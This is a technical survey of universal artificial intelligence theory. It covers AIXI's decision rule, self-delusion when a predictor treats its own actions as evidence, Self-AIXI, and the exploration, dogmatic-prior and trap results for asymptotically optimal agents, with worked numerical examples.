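Ebtekar and colleagues claim that we need universal induction to understand why practical algorithms generalise, though they say it is not a practical algorithm itself. Their example is image classifiers that recognise water birds by the water in the background. If $M^q$ would make the same mistake given the same pictures, the algorithm is not at fault and the remedy is to supply more information. If $M^q$ would avoid the mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm may be possible. Nobody can run $M^q$ to find out, but we can sometimes reason about what the data support.

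Sterkenburg doubts even the explanatory claim. For any computable learning method, one can design a universal machine on which, within suitable limits on computation, the only program that runs is that method. Every computable learning method therefore counts as an approximation of universal induction. Calling a successful learner an approximation explains nothing until someone has chosen a machine and defended the choice, and that defence will look much like an argument for a particular bias. As advice to engineers, Sterkenburg says, the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. It would be more useful to ask what bias a learner has and which data suit it.

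This objection is strong against loose claims of approximation, but weaker against bounds for a machine fixed in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a computable scheme that runs all programs in parallel and divides the time among them. It competes with every rival whose program is both short and fast, although its running time grows exponentially with the length of that program. *From SLT to AIT*, a post on LessWrong, derives a weaker error bound for a bounded, computable form of induction over programs, and finds that this form is still somewhat independent of the choice of machine. A computable learner can thus keep part of the guarantee. Whether trained neural networks have a bias of this kind is an empirical question.

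The claim that an intelligent system must *implement* universal induction is much harder to defend. By Putnam's argument, no computable system does. If human brains are computable, for every person there is a computable sequence that the person would never learn to predict, so strictly requiring universality would rule out all humans and machines. The counting argument does establish that a general learner needs a bias, but how broad that bias must be depends on the range of problems the learner will face.

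## Turning predictions into actions

A predictor with a suitable bias, universal or not, produces only probabilities, but an agent also has to choose what to do. Hutter proposes adding one rule, which picks actions by their expected reward. The claim that this is enough for general intelligence depends on several premises, some of which are much more plausible than others.

### Why induction plus choice might be enough

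*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from the premise that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a value to each possible history or outcome. If an agent knows how its environment responds to each action, the best action under decision theory is the one with the highest expected utility. Most agents don't know how their environment responds and have to infer it from experience, which universal induction can do for any computable source. This reasoning underlies Rathmanner and Hutter's formula of induction plus decision making.

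The first premise is hard to refute, partly because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. The premise is substantive only if someone fixes the function in advance. AIXI receives its function from outside, as a reward signal.

Combining the two theories is riskier, since two optimal parts need not make an optimal whole. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) concludes that if the optimality theorems for induction and for decision theory carry over to the combined model, the result is a universal model of an optimal rational agent. In the 2003 paper, Hutter lists universal optimality as a "claim" rather than a theorem, and notes that no active agent can have reward guarantees like the loss bounds for prediction.

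The 2009 paper also calls AIXI the first complete theory of AI, one that reduces the conceptual problems to computational ones. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that "complete" means the definition has no gaps for a designer to fill, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the prior open. A theory can be complete in this sense even if no one has shown that the agent it defines is intelligent. But a precise definition is still useful, because computing power alone would not solve the AI problem. Hutter observes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because that task is hard even to define well.

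### AIXI's rule, term by term

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment $\mu$. Always taking the action with the highest expected reward at the next step can still fail. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward comes from winning. Almost every move earns nothing immediately, so the next reward is no guide to a good move. Small rewards for captured pieces would not help much, since an agent that looks only one step ahead would still play very badly.

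The agent therefore has to consider the total reward up to some final step $m$. Write $h$ for the history so far and $e$ for the next *percept*, meaning the observation and the reward $r$ together. The best achievable total from step $k$ onwards is

$$V_k(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h, a)\,\big[\, r + V_{k+1}(h, a, e)\,\big],$$

with $V_{m+1} = 0$, because nothing counts after the end. One can compute this backwards, starting from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters. At each earlier step, the agent averages over what the environment might do and then takes the action with the best average. Computer scientists call this procedure *expectimax*.

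AIXI follows the same procedure with the universal mixture in place of $\mu$. Written out in full, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for the reference machine $U$. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the given series of percepts, which excludes any program that fails to reproduce the percepts the agent has already received. These programs are all deterministic, but noisy environments need no separate term because Hutter treats them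 as mixtures of deterministic ones.

The square bracket contains the total reward from now until step $m$. Each sum to its left averages over the possible percepts at one step, and each maximum picks the best action at one step. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. Its plan can therefore specify different later actions for different percepts.

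The formula does not determine the horizon $m$, so someone has to choose a lifetime, a sliding window of a fixed number of steps, or a discount that gives later rewards less weight. Hutter calls this choice the only non-trivial dependence in the model. The horizon can certainly change what the agent does, but Hutter's claim understates the effect of the reference machine, because an artificially constructed one can distort the prior.

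### Two actions and two steps

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely. With one step left, A is better because B's expected reward is only 0.5. With two steps left, the agent has five plans worth comparing.

| Plan | Total if B pays 1 | Total if B pays 0 | Expected total |
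|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A, then B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B, then A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B, then B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B, then B again if it paid, otherwise A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The best plan starts with B and is the only plan in the table with a branch. If the agent had to commit to both actions in advance, it would do best to play A twice, so B is worth trying because the calculation alternates maxima and sums.

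A predictor gives the same probabilities for the next reward whether one step remains or two. Planning adds a calculation of what the agent could do with the information. Trying B lowers expected reward by 0.1 at the first step. Half the time, the agent learns that B gives 1, and it then earns 0.4 more at the second step than it would have from A. The average gain is 0.2, twice the first-step loss. The agent therefore explores because it expects to earn more that way, without any explicit rule for curiosity.

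A longer horizon strengthens the case for trying B. With $n$ steps left, playing A throughout earns $0.6n$, while trying B first earns $0.8n - 0.3$ on average. Over 100 steps, A earns 60 and trying B first earns an average of 79.7. An agent with a sliding window of one step would still play A all 100 times, because A has the higher expected reward at each single step. With an infinite future and a discount that multiplies the weight of rewards by $\gamma$ at each step, trying B is better whenever $\gamma$ is above one third.

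This free exploration goes only as far as the prior justifies. If the agent gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that B pays 1, it should try B only when

$$n > \frac{1.5\,(1-p)}{p}.$$

For $p = 1/1024$, the weight of a hypothesis with a ten-bit program, that means at least 1,535 steps. With fewer steps left, the agent never collects the data that could correct its prior, whereas a predictor receives its data regardless of what it predicts. This is the main reason the guarantees for prediction do not carry over to AIXI.

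### Faculties without modules

AIXI's formula has no separate terms for reasoning, memory or creativity. In the 2012 paper, Hutter argues that it doesn't need them and goes through about a dozen faculties to show where each would come from.

Some faculties are built into AIXI. Planning is the alternation of maxima and sums in its formula, memory is perfect because the formula contains the whole history, and knowledge consists of the short programs that fit that history. The argument for most other faculties is indirect. If a faculty helps an agent collect reward, an agent that maximises expected reward will behave as if it had that faculty. Hutter expects AIXI to be highly creative for this reason, but says that nobody has yet formalised or proved it. Nobody has explored how different kinds of memory, such as short-term and long-term, would arise from the programs either. Hutter also reports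 only weak and limited results on whether AIXI predicts optimally when rewarded for correct predictions, although one would expect it to. However, there is a proof that AIXI can learn from a teacher's examples, which gives some support to the general approach.

Deduction is a good test because people often regard logical reasoning as the core of intelligence, and AIXI's architecture does not include it. Hutter treats logic as a limiting case of inductive reasoning that applies when probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1. If a conclusion follows from several premises, its probability is at least one minus the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. With two premises at 99 per cent each, the conclusion has a probability of at least 98 per cent. With a hundred such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, though a logician who took them all as certain would still accept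 the conclusion. If each of the hundred premises has a probability of 99.999 per cent, the guaranteed minimum is 99.9 per cent, and ordinary logic is a good approximation.

This explains why an inductive agent could rely on logic, but not that AIXI would learn to use it. Hutter says it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so helps it collect reward. But AIXI doesn't need deduction for much of what people use it for. People deduce what a theory implies because running through every case would take too long. AIXI has unlimited computation and runs every program to the end of the horizon, so it may not need deduction at all. The version Hutter designed in the 2003 paper, which limits time and program length, did need a separate implementation of first-order logic and a proof system.

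Self-awareness is a harder case. Hutter suggests that an agent is self-aware, in a technical sense, if it has and uses a model of itself as well as of the world, including aspects of its own algorithm. He leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware in this sense. It appears not to be, because actions enter its formula only as inputs to the programs and as choices to maximise over, so no hypothesis predicts what the agent will do. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) likewise says that AIXI plans its decisions and does not predict them. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that could predict its own behaviour would clearly earn more reward here, but this faculty does not emerge because AIXI's hypotheses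 cannot express it. The general argument for emergence therefore works only for faculties that the agent's hypotheses and actions can express.

### When a predictor treats its own actions as evidence

AIXI's separation of actions from predictions causes this blind spot. An alternative without that separation is to train a sequence model on recordings of an expert at work, with the expert's actions and observations in a single stream. To act, the model predicts the expert's next action and carries it out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can fail even when the model is perfect. The group, at DeepMind, included Hutter and Legg.

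In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns the exact probabilities from recordings of the expert, but does not see where the prize is beforehand. It works well as a passive predictor: it gives each box a probability of one half of being the expert's choice, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

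If the model now chooses the box by sampling from its own prediction and picks box 1, it again predicts a prize with certainty, because in every recording the person who opened box 1 found a prize there. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2. The correct probability is one half, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*. A fast-food restaurant's chatbot could make the same error if it guessed that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treated its own sentence as evidence that they are.

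The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which is a term from the theory of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. Up to rescaling, the two ways of updating on $a$ and $o$ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

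$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The second formula, for an intervention, leaves out the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence that an informed expert's choice would have provided. The agent still learns from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action. Before it opens the box, the probability of a prize is then

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

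Better prediction can't fix the problem, because the model in the example already has the exact probabilities of the recordings. A universal predictor with enough of the same recordings would make the same mistake. The recordings also don't determine the right answer. If the expert's choice of box caused the prize to appear there, the recordings would look identical, but the model would then be right to expect a prize whichever box it picked. Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, and a passive record of actions and observations may not show that.

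Asking the model for good results causes a similar error. Suppose the recordings come from someone who plays the game with actions A and B and knows B's reward. The player takes B when its reward is 1, and otherwise takes A and gets 0.6. Given a reward of 1, a model of these recordings assigns probability 1 to action B. But for an agent that doesn't know B's reward, the expected reward of B on a single turn is only 0.5, less than the 0.6 from A. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action, so treating it as an observation gives false information about the hidden facts.

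The delusion arises only when a hidden fact influenced the expert's choices. If the model also observes the location of the prize, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, and rich observations often reveal enough to limit the damage. Even when the fact stays hidden, the corrected procedure gives a usable agent. At each step, the agent draws a possible $\theta$ according to its current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that $\theta$ were true. This method is called *Thompson sampling*, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's. It doesn't search over future rewards, but it takes its choice rule from the expert, who already knew what to aim for.

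AIXI's design avoids the delusion. Its programs receive actions as inputs rather than predicting them, so only percepts change a program's weight. Ortega and colleagues note that control theory and reinforcement learning in general avoid the error in the same way, by keeping the agent outside the probabilistic model.

### Predicting oneself instead of planning

AIXI's search is wasteful because it examines every branch again after each new percept and keeps nothing from the previous search. Practical systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, avoid some of this repeated work. They train a network to predict the moves their search recommends, so that later searches start from better guesses. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with an agent called Self-AIXI.

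Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, $\xi$, is AIXI's mixture over environments. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies, and it predicts the agent's own future actions from its past ones. The agent estimates the value $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$ of each available action, which is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Then it takes the best one:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}, a).$$

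This formula has a maximum only at the present step, whereas AIXI's has one at every future step. By the agent's own estimate, the action with the highest value is at least as good as what $\zeta$ would have done on average. That action then becomes part of the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, and the next estimates are based on a slightly better future self. The agent treats its own actions as evidence only about its policy. Only percepts change the weights on environments, so the prize-or-frog delusion does not arise.

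How well this works depends on the agent's confidence in its own later choices. In the earlier game with actions A and B, suppose two steps are left and the self-model assigns probability $s$ to picking the better action at the second step. Starting with B is then worth $0.8 + 0.5s$, and starting with A is worth $1.1 + 0.1s$. If the self-model predicts a random choice, so that $s = 0.5$, these values are 1.05 and 1.15, and the agent starts with A. It starts with B, as AIXI does, only if $s$ is above 0.75.

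Suppose the agent plays this game many times, with B's payoff redrawn each time. At the second step, it always picks the better action, because no later behaviour is left to predict. But as long as it starts with A, it learns nothing more about B, so it picks A again at the second step. The policy "always play A" fits this record as well as "play whichever is better" does. The agent may therefore never become confident enough to try B, even though it would make good use of the result. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island, but never jumps in because it isn't sure it would swim rather than let itself sink.

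Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, under two assumptions that exclude such cases. One is that the mixture over policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which is hard to arrange because that policy is defined in terms of the mixture. The other is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on its behaviour after actions it would not normally take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds except in some exotic cases, but Wyeth objects that requiring it is essentially assuming the conclusion. Wyeth also proposed a more transparent theorem for a closely related agent, but later marked the proof as broken. That theorem requires the agent to start out nearly certain of the truth about its environment and its own policy.

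Later work has largely closed both gaps. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. They kept the off-policy condition, which Kim and Lee (2026) removed in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by making the agent act at random a small fraction $\tau$ of the time. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, each action has a probability of at least 0.05 at every step, and any particular series of three actions has a probability of at least one in 8,000. The agent keeps trying actions it would otherwise avoid, so large errors about them cannot last indefinitely. In the game with A and B, the agent will sometimes start with B by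 chance and see itself choose well afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI with this addition eventually comes within a fixed margin of the best possible performance. The margin cannot shrink to zero while $\tau$ stays fixed, because the random actions never stop.

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI. Both modelled the environment with context tree weighting, a fast predictor, and estimated the value of actions with 500 simulated futures per step. The AIXI version chose its simulated actions at random, while the Self-AIXI version used a learned model of its own behaviour. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

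| Task | AIXI version | Self-AIXI version |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The self-model made a clear difference in the last three tasks and no significant difference in the first two. The evidence is modest because there was only a single run per task, and earlier work had shown that the AIXI version can also reach optimal performance on the last three with more data and computation. The results suggest that a self-model makes a limited search more effective. They don't test whether self-prediction can replace planning, because both programs still searched through simulated futures.

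Self-AIXI comes closer than AIXI to being self-aware in Hutter's technical sense, because it uses a model of its own behaviour. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI keeps this model separate from its model of the environment, and so does not model itself as part of the world.

Self-AIXI still compares the available actions at each step and takes the one with the highest predicted reward, although Wyeth and colleagues describe it as replacing planning entirely. Without that comparison, the agent would draw its next action from $\zeta$ and continue its past behaviour. In the game with A and B, an agent that had always chosen at random would do so again at the last step. If it knew nothing about B at that point, it would earn 0.55, even though it estimated the reward for A at 0.6. Kim and Lee's own agent, which has no model of the environment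 and predicts only how much reward will follow each action, also makes this comparison.

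## Learning by acting: exploration and irreversible mistakes

An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it avoids can last forever. A predictor doesn't have this problem. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, gives the example of forecasting the movement of the planets, which the forecast doesn't affect.

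### A door with no way back

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 at every step while it stays in a room with a one-way door. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to the other side giving no reward at any step, and 0.1 to it giving 1 at every step. It therefore expects an average reward of only 0.1 per step from leaving, so it stays. Staying provides no evidence about the other side, so the probabilities don't change and the agent stays at every later step. If the other side in fact gives 1, the agent misses out on 400 in reward over 1,000 steps and never learns that it was wrong. A predictor with the same beliefs, watching the rewards on the other side, would have a log loss of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, on the first reward and none afterwards.

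A longer horizon doesn't help, because trying the door means leaving the room for good. In the earlier game with actions A and B, the agent could try B once and go back to A, so even a probability of 0.1 would have justified a trial with 14 or more steps left. The agent's reasoning here is sound, since its choice is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it has the highest expected value under the agent's prior. If the agent's beliefs matched how often such doors lead somewhere good, agents that always walked through would average only 0.1.

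An agent can also stop exploring when a trial would sacrifice very little reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The agent starts with probability 1/2 that the reward is always 0 and 1/4 that it is 1 from the beginning, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.46. The agent never tries it again, so it misses the rewards if they begin at step 10,000.

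Hutter conjectured that AIXI would at least eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. The same is true of any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over computable environments.

### Priors that forbid exploration

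The probability of 0.9 in the door example was arbitrary. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a universal prior can encode the same kind of belief about every departure from a chosen policy. They call such a prior a *dogmatic prior*.

The construction starts from any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. For any small positive number $\varepsilon$, consider the new mixture

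$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts give the same probability to everything it observes, so their rescaled weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. A deviation can earn reward only if $\xi$ is right, so with values between 0 and 1, its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI with this prior therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects a value of more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

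With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a policy that earns a steady 0.02 per step is enough to keep the agent from ever trying anything else. Yet the new mixture predicts almost as well as the old one. It gives every series of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability that $\xi$ gives, so by dominance its total log loss is at most 7.6 bits higher. So a change of reference machine that adds at most 7.6 bits to a predictor's loss can make an agent follow a bad policy for its whole life, which is why AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

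Dogmatism can make AIXI fail even at prediction. Suppose the reward is 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI averages 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. If the agent maximizes only its next reward, the problem disappears because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with a random key that covers the whole lifetime. All keys are equally likely, so the agent expects the same outcomes whatever it does, and every policy is optimal under this prior.

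These results also undermine the Legg–Hutter score, which AIXI is guaranteed to maximise only if both use the same reference machine. For any particular AIXI, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. A universal mixture can give this environment a weight of 0.99. Under that mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also come arbitrarily close to the maximum score if the reference machine gives a dogmatic prior for that policy.

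Another result in AIXI's favour was that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg counted this among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after $\pi$'s choice and 0 forever after any other. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

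Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine. Their proofs use contrived machines and don't show that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary one, but they do show that any guarantee for AIXI needs some assumption about the machine. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that the chosen machine and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

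### What it could mean to act optimally

Some definitions of optimality ask too much and others too little, as Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out. Acting optimally from the first step would require knowing the environment in advance, whereas Pareto optimality excludes nothing. The definitions in between compare the agent with one that knows the environment, starting from the same history. Let $V_\mu^\pi(h)$ be the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V_\mu^*(h)$ be the highest value any policy could achieve from there. The gap is

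$$V_\mu^*(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h).$$

A general learner should make this gap vanish over time in every environment, but there are several ways to state that condition.

| Notion | Requirement | Which policies meet it among all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Highest expected value under a given prior | AIXI, for its own prior |
| Pareto optimal | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy |
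| Self-optimising | The gap goes to zero on every possible history | None |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | The gap goes to zero, with probability one, on histories the agent itself produces | No deterministic policy, but some randomised ones |
| Asymptotically optimal in mean | The expected gap goes to zero | Thompson sampling |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The gap, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero with probability one | Some exploring agents, but not AIXI |

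Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. The door example shows why this result doesn't cover all computable environments. If the agent stays in the room forever, its history is the same whether the other side gives a reward of 1 or nothing. A self-optimising policy must eventually leave in the first case and settle on staying in the second, so no policy can be self-optimising in both. Strong asymptotic optimality is easier to satisfy because it depends only on the history the agent actually experiences. An agent that leaves immediately has no gap on the other side, even if it gets no reward there, because no policy could get more from that position.

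A simple example separates strong asymptotic optimality from weak. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. The agent picks the worse action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps. The average gap between its value and the optimal value goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap at each mistake is at least 0.1, and the mistakes never stop, so it is not strongly optimal. Optimality in mean also allows endless mistakes, but requires their probability to go to zero. Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

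### Why a deterministic agent cannot be strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved this with an environment that has two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, any deterministic policy that is strongly optimal there can choose "down" three times in a row only finitely often, because each such run puts its value more than 0.13 below the optimal value. So after some step $T$, it never chooses "down" three times in a row again.

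A second environment differs from this one only after step $T$. "Up" still gives a reward of 0.5, but choosing "down" three times in a row unlocks a reward of 1, which the agent receives from the third choice onwards for as long as it keeps choosing "down". The agent never chooses "down" three times in a row, so it sees what it saw before and behaves in the same way. Its value is at most 0.5, while choosing "down" throughout is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the gap never closes. The second environment is computable, so a strongly optimal policy would have to succeed there too.

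The weak notion allows endless exploration. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy usually acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits its history. At step $n$, it starts a burst of about $\log n$ random actions with probability $1/n$. The bursts get longer because finding a hidden reward may take a long series of actions. They take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, and the average reward lost to them per step goes to zero.

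This policy is incomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter show that any deterministic, weakly optimal policy must be. The argument resembles Putnam's: given a computable policy, one can build a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from that policy. Weak optimality also depends on discounting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that a deterministic policy can achieve it only if the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age. Otherwise, finding a hidden reward could take a search as long as the agent's whole past, and repeated searches would take up a constant share of its life.

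The proof that strong optimality is impossible applies only to deterministic agents. A randomised agent's value is an average over its possible future choices, so the gap between its value and the optimal value can go to zero even if it keeps exploring forever. For example, an agent that explores at step $n$ with probability $1/n$ explores infinitely often, even though that probability goes to zero. Leike and Hutter listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015, citing the result for deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) then constructed a randomised agent, Inq, that achieves it in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring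 goes to zero.

Simpler rules don't work at this level of generality. An agent that acts at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss an effect that is visible only at exponentially rare moments. Making this probability fall more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because some environments have even rarer effects.

### Thompson sampling and its price

Leike and colleagues studied a Thompson sampling agent that works out the best behaviour for itself, rather than taking it from an expert as the version described earlier did. The agent draws an environment from its current probabilities, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. An effective horizon is long enough to include most of the discounted future.

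Thompson sampling repairs the Bayesian agent's failure to learn because the true environment's weight never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. When the agent draws a false environment that predicts more reward than the agent can actually get, acting on that prediction exposes the error. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment.

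They also showed that this agent is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent can collect a steady reward of 0.5 or make a two-step detour along a path that may have opened to a reward of 1. Whenever it draws a hypothesis in which the path is open, it takes both steps, even though turning back after the first would be better if the path is closed. The detours become less likely but never stop. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value after the first step of each detour is at least 0.045 below the optimal value.

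Thompson sampling's exploration can lose a lot of expected reward under the agent's own prior. In another example, one option gives a reward of 0.99. Among 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the 0.99 every time, so over 100 steps it gets 1 less in total than an agent that knew the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less.

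In the door example, the loss from exploring can be permanent. At each draw, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the hypothesis in which the other side yields a reward of 1, and if it does, it leaves. The probability that it has left reaches 90 per cent after 22 draws and keeps rising towards 100 per cent. If the agents' original beliefs were well calibrated, nine out of ten of them end up with nothing.

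The theorem about regret excludes such cases. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best informed policy from the beginning. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero if the environment is *recoverable*, meaning roughly that the harm from earlier bad actions fades over time. The result also requires conditions on the discounting, such as a horizon that doesn't grow too fast. An agent stuck on the wrong side of the door loses 0.6 at every step, so its regret per step doesn't go to zero.

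Another remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that optimistic agents become optimal in any finite class of environments, and notes that Bayesian agents can fail to do so even in such a class. The door example is a class of two environments, and an optimistic agent would leave at the first step.

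### Agents that try everything

The danger of going through the door extends beyond these particular designs. Cohen and colleagues proved that in a world where destruction remains possible, exploring enough to become asymptotically optimal leads to disaster. They assume that no behaviour in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. Then, for a strongly optimal agent and any event, with probability one the event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would normally have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

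The proof depends on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action $n$ times and will never try it again, although it keeps having the opportunity. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent's experience never rules this environment out. In that environment, the agent's value would stay below the maximum it could reach with one more try. A strongly optimal agent must close this gap there too, so it can never stop trying. If each try has a probability of at least 0.001 of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is at most 0.005 per cent.

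Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents: either the event happens or it stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a positive share of the agent's time. The agents that Cohen and colleagues review, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough could fly. It seemed unlikely, but never trying might have meant missing out on flying for a lifetime. A strongly optimal agent that kept getting the opportunity would have to keep jumping for as long as it was able to.

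Researchers already knew that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because none of its actions would make any difference. *AIXIjs* (2017) adds that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it is "sufficiently gung-ho in its exploration that it eventually falls into traps". The newer theorem makes this precise for very general environments.

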